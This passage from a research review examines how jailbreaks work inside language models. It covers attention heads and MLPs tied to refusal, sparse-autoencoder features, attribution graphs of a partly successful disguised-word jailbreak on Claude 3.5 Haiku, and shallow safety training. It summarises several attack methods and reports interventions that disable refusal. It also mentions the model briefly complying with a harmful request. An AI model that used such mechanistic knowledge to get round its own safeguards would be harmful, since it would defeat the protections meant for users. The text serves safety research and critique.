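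The result for Llama Guard 2 is the most relevant to chat models, because it has the same architecture. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, the heads that mattered most for classifying ordinary text were in layers 7 to 14, while the heads most vulnerable to the attack were in the first two layers. None of the BERT or RoBERTa runs separated the two groups completely, so this separation may not be common. If it also occurs when suffixes jailbreak chat models, an analysis that starts from the heads that normally produce a refusal, as Arditi and colleagues' did, would show the result of the attack but not where it begins.

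## Which attention heads and layers behave differently under a jailbreak?

Adversarial suffixes act through attention, but other jailbreaks rewrite the whole prompt, so their effects could begin in different heads or layers. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering seven attacks on five chat models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B). An earlier version (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was titled *JailbreakLens*.

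### From a probe to a score for each component

The researchers took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each. For example, a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. They trained probes on 70% of the pairs to classify activations at the last token of the prompt as safe or harmful, and tested them on the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the probes' accuracy approached 99% from about layer 10.

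Each probe gives a direction that runs from harmful to safe. To interpret it, the researchers looked for the words it points towards, using the vectors that convert the model's final activation into word probabilities. For two of the three kinds of probe they tried, the safe end pointed towards words such as "Sure" and the harmful end towards "cannot" and "Sorry". The third, a linear classifier, was slightly more accurate, but most of the words it pointed towards made no sense.

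The probes may partly detect refusal instead of harm, because "Sure" and "Sorry" describe replies, not requests. Zhao and colleagues identified the same problem at the last template token.

The researchers then scored every attention head and MLP by how far its output favours the refusal word over the agreement word:

refusal score = output · u(Sorry) − output · u(Sure)

Here u is the vector for a word. If a head outputs (3, 1, 0), and u(Sorry) is (2, 0, 0) and u(Sure) is (0, 1, 0), the score is 6 − 1 = 5. The researchers averaged the scores over harmful requests to find components that promote refusal, and over harmless requests to find those that promote agreement. They then ranked the components and kept those above the widest gap in the ranking.

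In Llama 2 7B, head 14 in layer 21 promotes refusal and head 4 in layer 26 promotes agreement. The most important MLP is in layer 22 and mainly promotes agreement. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, which has the same base model.

The refusal head may only supply suitable opening words. Its output corresponds to "sorry" and fragments of similar words on harmful requests, and to greetings such as "Hello" and "welcome" on harmless ones. Earlier computation could already have determined whether the model refuses.

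### How seven attacks affect the two heads

He et al. measured both heads under each attack. In the table, a value of 1 is the average level on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and the average level on harmless requests for the agreement head. The last column gives each attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
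| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 | – |
| Harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 36% |
| GPTFuzz (mutated human-written prompts) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 26% |
| ReNeLLM (request hidden in a routine task) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 41% |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted coding task) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 37% |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 23% |
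| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 24% |
| PAIR (rewriting by other language models) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 30% |

The paper's table does not fully support its conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal component and strengthens the agreement component. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at its full level, and AutoDAN barely raises the agreement head. For DeepInception, the text describes the refusal head as completely suppressed but misprints its value as 0.9997 instead of the table's 0.0997.

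A weaker pattern holds in Llama 2 7B. The three most successful attacks reduced activity in the refusal head to less than half its normal level and raised activity in the agreement head to its full level. GPTFuzz reduced the refusal head's activity more than two of those attacks did, but it hardly affected the agreement head and succeeded less often.

The pattern does not hold in Vicuna 7B. CodeChameleon was the most successful attack on that model, with a 68% success rate, yet it left the refusal head at 1.00 and raised the agreement head only to 0.50. The refusal head is also less specific to harmful requests there. Harmless requests put it at 0.43, and at 0.56 in Llama 3 8B, so a high reading doesn't necessarily mean the model will refuse.

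The timing of the measurement may explain some of the exceptions. At the end of the prompt, these heads help choose the first word of the reply. Some jailbroken replies, such as the paper's AutoDAN example, open with a refusal and then answer the request anyway. One would expect a refusal head to be active at the start of such a reply.

### What the correlation shows

He and colleagues also tested whether the probe results correlate with the heads' activity. For each jailbreak prompt, they compared the probe's estimate that the prompt is safe with the activity of the agreement head minus that of the refusal head. The correlation ranged from 0.64 in Vicuna 7B to 0.79 in Llama 2 7B. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, about 41% to 62%.

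Some of this agreement follows from the method, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words that define the component scores, and each head's output is part of the activation that later layers pass on to the probe. The two measures would probably correlate even if neither head had much influence on whether the model refuses.

The correlation also doesn't establish what caused what. The heads could shift the activation towards the safe side, or an earlier change could affect both the heads and the probe. The scores are labeled causal effects in the paper's algorithm, but the experiments only involve observing the components.

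The samples may also be small. If the published p-values come from the usual correlation test, each correlation is based on roughly 15 to 30 prompts. Those prompts span seven attacks, so a few large differences between attacks could produce much of the correlation, even if the two measures were only loosely related within each attack.

### Why scoring by output words favours late layers

A component can promote refusal directly, when its contribution to the final activation raises the probability of "Sorry". It can also promote refusal indirectly, by writing information that later components use. The refusal score measures only the direct effect.

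Suppose that, in the earlier example, an early head detects harm and writes (0, 0, 4) to the residual stream. Both words' vectors are zero in the third component, so this head scores zero. A late head reads the third component and, when it is high, outputs (3, 1, 0), which scores 5. Removing the early head would stop the late head from producing this output and eliminate the whole refusal signal, yet all of the signal would be attributed to the late head.

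In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, He and colleagues found that the important components appear from about layer 20 onward, and that earlier layers contribute little directly. Their method would tend to give this result even if the model detected harm much earlier.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compared prompts on politically censored topics and harmful requests with matched controls. In Qwen3 8B, it found a head in layer 17 that likely influences refusal through later heads. This head accounted for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output and ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads. But when Frank disabled it, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less to refusal. He calls the layer 17 head a gate and the later heads amplifiers.

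The gate had little effect on its own. Swapping its activation between sensitive and control prompts changed the gap between the two by at most about 1%. Frank tested only ten heads this way, so a more important one could exist. He found a similar gate in Phi-4-mini, where 32 of 33 replies were still refusals after he disabled it. When he disabled ten heads across several layers, only eight replies were refusals. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a chain of heads rather than a single one.

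Frank also encoded the prompts with a substitution cipher, and the gate's measured influence fell by about 99% in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, and by 70% in Qwen3 8B. In Phi-4-mini, a signal related to the sensitive content still appeared under the cipher, but only in layers after the gate. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, because the component that would normally start a refusal doesn't respond to the encoded prompt.

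In Phi-4-mini, copying the gate's normal activation into the runs with encoded prompts raised the number of refusals from zero to 58 out of 120. The same change restored no refusals in Qwen3 8B, but that model had refused only nine of the 120 prompts without the cipher, by the same automated count. The models mostly decoded the encoded prompts or treated them as puzzles, so the experiments explain missing refusals better than they explain harmful answers.

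### Earlier searches for safety heads, layers and neurons

Studies that intervene on a model's components can find components that studies of its output words miss. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disrupted each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, one at a time. Disrupting most heads barely changed how often the model answered harmful requests, but disrupting a few changed it a lot. The most important head, labelled 2-26, is apparently in layer 2, nearly 20 layers before the refusal head in JailbreakScope.

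The researchers tested two ways of intervening on one to five attention heads, with very different results. Stopping the heads from attending selectively to particular words raised the attack success rate by an average of 68 percentage points on one set of requests and 63 on another. Shrinking the heads' output while leaving their attention unchanged raised it by an average of 2 points on the first set and 0 on the second.

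Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract information the model needs to recognise harm, and that other components can hide the loss of a head's output. But if a head's only role were to supply that information, shrinking its output should also have mattered. A head with disrupted attention still produces output, which may mislead later layers. Disrupting attention and shrinking output also identified mostly different heads, so the results do not compare two ways of removing the same head.

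*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gives another reason to think that a model can still refuse after losing individual heads. The study removed the attention layers of a 40-layer model one at a time and tested it on 16 requests that the intact model refused. Removing the first attention layer cut refusals from 100% to 69% and made the replies less coherent. Removing any other attention layer left refusals near 100%. The study did not test the removal of MLPs.

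Other studies examined whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified a small block of layers as crucial for safety. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that parameters within a narrow band of layers are enough to account for refusal, while the parameters that support harmful answers are spread across much more of the model. This suggests a jailbreak could affect a fairly compact part of the network and leave the ability to answer intact.

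He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues that found a sparse set of neurons whose activity strongly correlates with refusal. Many of these neurons also contribute to the model's general usefulness. Interventions vary widely in how much of a model they change. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison for Llama 2 7B, a neuron-level method changed about 5% of the parameters, a layer-level method about 3%, and their own method 0.018%, or three attention heads. These figures don't show how much of the model takes part in an ordinary refusal, because a small change in an early layer can disrupt everything after it.

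### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

Most of those searches used plain harmful requests, but Yin and colleagues looked for heads whose behavior changes when a jailbreak succeeds. They started with about 10,000 attempts using several kinds of jailbreak and kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken version. This left 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

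The researchers scored heads by how much they add to the refusal direction, not by their effect on output words. They took this direction from layer 14 in Llama 2 and layer 12 in Llama 3, then worked backwards through the heads' weights to calculate each head's contribution. A head in layer 2 can therefore score highly even if it has no direct effect on the word "Sorry".

One group of heads, in the early layers, responded to plain harmful requests but much less to jailbroken ones. A second group, in the middle layers, responded to both, and more strongly to the jailbroken ones. The refusal direction also stayed active in the middle layers during successful attacks, particularly in the layers that the safety-layers study had identified.

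Intervening on eight of the early heads raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 95% on requests the models normally refuse. Yin and colleagues say this is enough to cause a jailbreak, but that real attacks may work in other ways.

Their method has the opposite limitation to He and colleagues' score. It stops at layer 12 or 14, so it misses the later layers, including both of the heads that JailbreakScope singles out in Llama 2 7B. It also traces the signal only through attention heads, not MLPs. Their study finds that jailbreaks change early heads, while JailbreakScope finds changes in late heads, but much of that difference comes from which heads each method can detect. The two findings could be parts of one sequence, in which an attack weakens early heads and the late heads then promote different words.

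### Continuation heads and safety heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a single jailbreak in more detail. It moves a phrase that sounds like the start of an answer from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply, without changing its wording. In Llama 2 7B, the move raised the attack success rate from zero to between 16% and 58% on three sets of harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B answered some requests even before the move, and the attack success rate reached 68% on one set afterwards.

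The researchers suspected a conflict between heads that continue the text and heads that promote refusal. They looked for candidate heads in Llama 2 7B by applying path patching, a form of activation patching, to one head at a time. The strongest effects were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The paper says that jailbreak activations were patched into the refused run, but it interprets the score as if refused activations were patched into the jailbreak run, so the ranking is best treated as a shortlist.

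They then removed the ten leading heads one at a time. If the jailbreak worked more often without a head, they called it a safety head. If it worked less often, they called it a continuation head. The table shows the attack success rate after they removed three safety heads, three continuation heads, or three random heads.

| Requests | No heads removed | Safety heads removed | Continuation heads removed | Random heads removed |
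|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 24% | 38% | 20% | 23% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 75% | 44% | 58% |

Removing three random heads made almost no difference, so the effects depend on which heads are removed. But the researchers had sorted the heads by their effect on the same three sets, so the table is not an independent test of the two categories. Without the continuation heads, the jailbreak still worked at least 70% as often as before. These heads contribute to its success, but most of it must come from elsewhere.

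Strengthening the heads had larger effects. Raising three continuation heads to five times their normal strength increased the success rate to between 63% and 92%, while doing the same to three safety heads reduced it to between 4% and 16%. These figures need some caution because Deng and colleagues scored replies of at most 32 tokens by matching fixed rules. Such strong changes can produce broken replies, which this method may count as successes.

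To test what the safety heads do, the researchers also adapted Zhao and colleagues' method and had each model judge whether a request was harmful. Llama 2 7B normally classified 89% of harmful requests as harmful. This fell to 51.5% without the safety heads and rose to 96.2% with the heads at five times their strength. The heads seem to help that model recognise harm.

In Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, removing the safety heads left the rate at 97.1%, while strengthening them fivefold cut it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that these heads carry out refusals, so strengthening them makes the model answer "No" to the question about harm. The drop could also simply mean that a fivefold change disrupts the model's judgement. Removing the heads did not change the rate, so there is little evidence that Qwen2.5 normally relies on them to judge harm.

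### Attention detects harm and MLPs promote refusal

Most of these studies focus on attention heads. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared attention with MLPs in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each pair was a base model and the version its developers had trained to follow instructions.

One study trained probes on what each attention layer and each MLP adds to the residual stream. In all 36 models, harmfulness was easier to read from attention than from MLPs, especially in the early layers. The study also measured how much more each addition shifts the prediction towards refusal words for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In all 18 trained models, MLPs contributed more to this difference than attention did.

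The second measurement relies on output words, so it also favours late layers. The comparison with the base models is more informative because the same bias applies to both. Training increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs, and the median share from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. But training did not make harmfulness consistently easier to read.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention parameters in a safety-trained model with those of its base model, and the model remained nearly as safe. Safety training may therefore leave the way attention detects harm largely unchanged, and adjust the later MLPs to turn that detection into a refusal. This could also explain why Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B share important heads despite their different training.

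Weng and colleagues tested the link between early attention and later MLPs by changing early attention outputs, which shifted the final refusal signal. When they reset the later MLP outputs to their original values, much of the shift disappeared. Resetting later attention outputs had a much smaller effect. So part of the influence of early attention on refusal passes through later MLPs.

They then measured the harm and refusal signals for four attacks in three models. ReNeLLM produced the weakest harm signal and a fairly weak refusal signal, and had the highest success rate. PAIR and AutoDAN left more of the harm signal but still had a weak refusal signal. GCG's refusal signal was close to that of plain harmful requests, and its success rate was lower. These are averages over each attack's prompts, so GCG's high refusal signal may come largely from the attempts that failed. Failed attempts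 could also largely explain GCG's reading of 1.00 on JailbreakScope's refusal head, since GCG succeeded on only 24% of requests to Llama 2 7B.

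## Can the computation behind a jailbreak be traced feature by feature?

An attention head or MLP usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so researchers can't tell from a change in its output what information changed. They also divide activations into smaller units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as weapons or the start of a sentence. In a few cases, researchers have traced features from the words of a jailbreak to the words of the reply.

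### Dividing an activation into features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give it in two steps. For an activation h,

- z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
- ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step turns h into a much longer list of numbers, z, one for each feature. The function σ sets most of them to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. The second step rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's number by that feature's vector and adding the results.

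The rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly. Suppose the original is (3.2, 1.9) and two features are active. The feature that responds to weapons has the vector (1, 0) and an activation of 3, and the feature that responds to requests has the vector (0, 1) and an activation of 2. The rebuilt activation is then (3, 2), which leaves an error of (0.2, −0.1). When researchers change a feature, they normally add this error back so that the rest of the activation stays the same, but they can't interpret the error.

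Feature names are also interpretations. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

### Connecting features in a graph

An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024. The transcoder imitates the model's MLPs, using 30 million features in place of their neurons. It doesn't imitate attention, so the researchers reused the attention weights the original model had computed for each prompt.

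They used this replacement model to draw attribution graphs. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and the errors. Each edge measures how much one node directly adds to another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses similar graphs, notes that these values are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on where the model attends.

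Suppose a "bomb" feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the input of a "dangerous request" feature. The edge between them therefore has a weight of 3. If a "make" feature adds 2 and an error node adds 1, the total input is 6, half of it from "bomb".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test an edge, researchers change the source feature in the original model and check whether the target feature and the reply change as expected from the graph. In the example, setting "bomb" to zero should halve the input to "dangerous request". Lindsey and colleagues often set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual activation instead of zero.

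Their first example is a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph contained an intermediate "Texas" step. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Some tests of this kind are uninformative because the method holds activations before a chosen layer at set values, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

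### How Haiku refuses a direct request

When a user asks Haiku directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activate features for dangerous requests and then features for harmful requests in general. The general features make Haiku more likely to start its response with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

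Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure across 200 varied harmful prompts. Features for particular dangers, which respond mostly to ordinary text, feed into features that are active mostly in conversations and respond to many kinds of harmful request. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these to a general refusal. The refusal features also formed several loose clusters, which fits other evidence for more than one refusal direction.

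### A jailbreak traced through Haiku

The traced jailbreak hides the word "bomb" in an innocent-looking phrase, so that Haiku has to assemble it from pieces. The jailbreak only partly works, because Haiku writes the word and gives one sentence of basic information but then refuses to continue. The table shows the harm features and the chance of a refusal at successive points in the reply.

| Point in the reply | Harm features | Refusal |
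|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | No feature for the assembled word | No refusal |
| After the word "bomb" | Two candidates, at about 30% and 10% of their level for the direct request | Negligible probability |
| After the reply restates the request | "Making a bomb" features at roughly 80% of that level | About 5% probability of a direct refusal |
| After the first word of the instructions | – | Haiku backs out in about 30% of completions |
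| After the sentence ends | Harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features | Haiku refuses |

Haiku initially fails to refuse because it never combines the letters into the concept of a bomb. Separate features each promote some of the letters, and the word appears only when their effects add up in the output. Haiku had about a 10% probability of misspelling the end of the word, which is consistent with this explanation.

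It is harder to explain why Haiku didn't refuse immediately after writing the word. The graph includes only active features, so it can't show why the refusal features stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues compared it with the graph for the direct request and hypothesized that features for bombs and for a how-to request were both active, but attention had not yet combined them into a request to make a bomb.

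They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature on the word, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried. The difference supports the hypothesis, but the "make a bomb" feature was activated far more strongly than normal. The test shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but it doesn't show that the feature's absence was the only thing preventing one.

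The harm features were strongly active once the reply had restated the request, but Haiku was already partway through a sentence. After it named the first ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until the clause or sentence ended.

According to the graph, the harmful-request features then combined with features for the start of a new sentence to promote the word "However". When the researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero and kept the attention weights fixed, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention weights change, with the features still at zero, Haiku kept complying. The "new sentence" features therefore seem important for starting the refusal, but they act mainly by changing attention, which the graph leaves out. A version of the prompt that discouraged sentence breaks also made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

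Both of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses fit this jailbreak, but at different points in the reply. At first the disguise keeps the harm features from activating, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Later the features are active, but the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence outweighs them, which is closer to competing objectives. A study that measured harmfulness only at the end of the prompt would have missed this second stage.

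This is still only one prompt, and slight changes to its wording made Haiku very likely to refuse earlier in the reply. Lindsey and colleagues think different jailbreaks probably work through different mechanisms. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, has published a graph of a jailbreak on another model. That graph also shows compliance and refusal competing, but at the first word of the reply. The most likely first words were "OK", which would begin partial compliance, and "I", which would begin a refusal.

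### A disguise that makes refusal more likely

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), members of the same team describe a jailbreak attempt that Haiku refuses. The prompt spells out the dangerous word more openly than the successful disguise does, and they had expected it to fall between that disguise and the direct request.

The graph showed features for the word "bomb" feeding directly into harmful-request features, without the "making a bomb" step. This suggested that the word "make" had little to do with the refusal. When the researchers used the same spelling to ask how to detect a bomb, Haiku still refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. It also refused a question about detecting a bomb when only the word "bomb" was spelled out. The researchers compared Haiku's replies to different prompts and confirmed that the unusual spelling had made it more likely to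 refuse.

The graph also helped explain the false accusation. Haiku had already begun to refuse, and completing the sentence required naming a harmful activity. When the researchers strongly suppressed the refusal features, the features for saying "making" disappeared, and Haiku correctly mentioned bomb detection.

But the graph didn't show why the spelling triggered a refusal. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features back to their sources, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks Haiku learned to refuse in training, but found no feature that would support this. They also ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

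### Do rerouted paths predict success?

A single graph can't show whether successful jailbreaks have a pattern in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a shared pattern by comparing graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each pair contains a harmless prompt and an attempted jailbreak. In one pair, the first prompt asks about cooking, and the second moves from cooking to a harmful request. Four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded.

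The researchers measured how much each jailbreak changed the strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph. A path's strength, A, is the product of its edge weights, and its rerouting score is

R = |A(jailbreak) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

If the weights along a path are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, they multiply to a strength of 0.1. If the middle weight then rises to 0.8, the strength rises to 0.2, and R is 1. The path-rerouting measure averages R over the 20 strongest paths. The other three measures count features or matches between the two graphs. The table gives each measure's correlation with jailbreak success.

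| Measure | First 6 layers | p | First 16 layers | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.258 |
| Share of features without a match | 0.210 | 0.264 | −0.119 | 0.532 |
| Number of suppressed features | −0.127 | 0.503 | −0.180 | 0.341 |
| Number of new features | 0.163 | 0.389 | −0.111 | 0.561 |

A correlation of 0.461 means path rerouting accounts for about 21% of the variation in success. The estimate depends on only four successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.72. The researchers tested four measures, and a simple correction for that raises the p-value from 0.010 to 0.04.

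The correlation then weakened when Wagle and colleagues included more layers. The rerouting scores from the two versions were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06. They blame poor reconstruction in the added layers and argue that the original result stands. But reconstruction was also poor in the first six layers, where they report that the transcoder explained only 21% of the variance in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5.

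Error nodes restore whatever the features miss, so adding them makes the replacement model match the original almost exactly. Without them, its predictions were extremely far from the original's. The paths run only through features, so they may leave out much of what the model computes. The edges also connect features only at the same token position, so they can't show attention carrying information from a request to the reply.

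The choice of prompts is another problem, because the harmless prompt differs from the jailbroken request in topic as well as disguise. Rerouting may therefore partly measure a change of topic. When the researchers tried 500 further pairs on unrelated topics, the score was zero for all of them because the two graphs in each pair shared no paths.

Wagle and colleagues found a clearer pattern in 11 attacks that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The four successes scored at least 0.88, and the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. But they chose this group after the main analysis and added one of the successes by hand.

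They also removed the three strongest new features from each of the four successful jailbreaks, but the model still didn't refuse in any of them. Their abstract describes experiments on several models and interventions that improve robustness, but the jailbreak experiments cover only one model, and no intervention worked. Path rerouting may be worth investigating, but these results don't show that changed paths cause jailbreaks.

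### Features that take over when others fail

Other studies use SAEs to find features that matter for refusal without drawing a whole graph. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of features whose removal makes a model answer a harmful request. They tested 861 requests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the features they found produced harmful answers to 33% of requests in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features produced five harmful answers in Gemma and none in Llama.

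The sets were large, with 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama across all the requests. Most of these features seemed to concern programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence.

Many of the features were also inactive on the requests for which they were needed. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the intervention, the number of harmful answers fell from roughly 284 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 603 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that the inactive features are back-ups that switch on when the model loses the others. If so, an attribution graph could miss them, because it includes only features that are active on the original prompt.

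But some of these features may not be back-ups for detecting harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the template's fixed tokens once the others were removed, and about 97% of those did so on the first token. That token comes before the request, so a feature's activation there can't depend on whether the request is harmful. These features could still affect refusal in a general way. When the researchers strengthened the back-up features on Gemma's first token, the model called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same test mostly produced broken text containing the word "no".

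*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) also suggests that refusal involves much of the network. It found that 28% to 48% of the components before the point of intervention were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of refusal steering. The paper calls this sparse, but the upper end of that range is nearly half of those components.

### Testing features on real jailbreaks

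Prakash and colleagues removed features while the models processed ordinary harmful requests, and left jailbreak prompts for future work. Assogba and colleagues studied jailbreak prompts by comparing SAE features on the same harmful request with and without jailbreak text around it, measuring only the tokens of the request itself. From 2,020 pairs, they kept the features that shifted consistently, then moved those features back towards their values for the plain request.

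Any difference they found must come from jailbreak text placed before the request, so the comparison can't detect what an adversarial suffix does.

The researchers tested the intervention on four models and 13 jailbreaks. For the same gain in safety, it preserved more of the models' usefulness than ordinary steering did, especially on jailbreaks the researchers hadn't used to choose the features, including attacks that rewrite the whole request. This is evidence that different jailbreaks change some of the same features, or at least that adjusting the same features can restore refusal.

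Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features. As safety rose, the models became steadily worse at following ordinary instructions, while their scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. General damage to the models should have lowered both scores, so this pattern fits the idea that many jailbreaks exploit instruction-following.

Assogba and colleagues point out that once the features and strength are fixed, the intervention amounts to adding one steering vector to the activation. The SAE helps choose a better vector, but the intervention doesn't show that the model itself computes with these features.

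### What feature tracing leaves out

Jailbreaks are hard for these tools to analyze because they often contain text unlike the tools' training data. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that error nodes often carry a substantial share of the causal influence in a graph, especially on complex or unusual prompts. In the failed jailbreak that Anthropic studied, error nodes obscured the source of the refusal.

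A graph can also predict the right output but show the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation is known. If A activates B and B activates C, the transcoder may learn a direct connection from A to C instead. Common training methods encourage this because they reward using fewer features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The chain from "making a bomb" to "harmful request" in Haiku could therefore be longer than the graph shows, though the interventions support the link between its ends.

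The features depend on the training run. Prakash and colleagues cite a study by Paulo and Belrose that found only about 30% overlap between the features of SAEs trained from different random starting points. Two SAEs may therefore give quite different lists of refusal features. Groups of features could be more stable than individual ones. Anthropic's update describes a study of features active on many tokens, where different training runs found the same subspaces but often divided them differently.

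Feature labels can also be misleading. Anthropic found that some features had seemed specific to making bombs because the example texts were too narrow, when the features also responded to usernames, code and slang. Prakash and colleagues assigned features to categories of harm based on the prompts that activated them, and these assignments agreed with people's interpretations only 13.4% of the time.

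Researchers mostly publish the graphs they can understand. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their examples a biased sample. The Haiku jailbreak comes from that quarter, so it shows how one jailbreak worked but not how often others work the same way.

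## How do internal signals change over a long answer, a conversation or a chain of reasoning?

In the Haiku jailbreak, the model began to answer and then refused. Other replies begin with a refusal and end with an answer, like the AutoDAN example in JailbreakScope. Most studies of jailbreaks read the activations only once, at the end of the prompt, so a prediction based on that reading can be right about how a reply begins but wrong about how it ends.

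### Safety training mainly changes the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training makes a difference. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers. They then ran each answer through a chat model and through its base model, the version without safety training. At every token of the answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the KL divergence:

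KL = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the chat model's probability for token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If the chat model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.02.

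For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once such an answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach the model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. A model that trains on its own replies soon opens nearly all of them with a refusal, so it is rarely penalised for what comes after a harmful opening. A refusal opening also prevents most harmful replies by itself. When the researchers started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

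They also tested the reverse case, in which the reply already contains the start of a harmful answer. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 2 7B Chat before and after further training on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

| Length of harmful opening | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
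| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The first five tokens of a harmful answer account for most of the rise in harmful completions. But even after 40 tokens, the original model did not go on to produce harmful content in 43% of cases, so its safety training must have some effect beyond the opening.

The further training also reduced GCG's success rate, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. This fits the idea that suffixes work largely by keeping the model from opening with its usual refusal, although Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix's influence on the template tokens still matters after the opening.

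Safety training methods differ in how far into a reply their effects extend. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Across three models, its staged method produced an average suppression of 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for a standard method.

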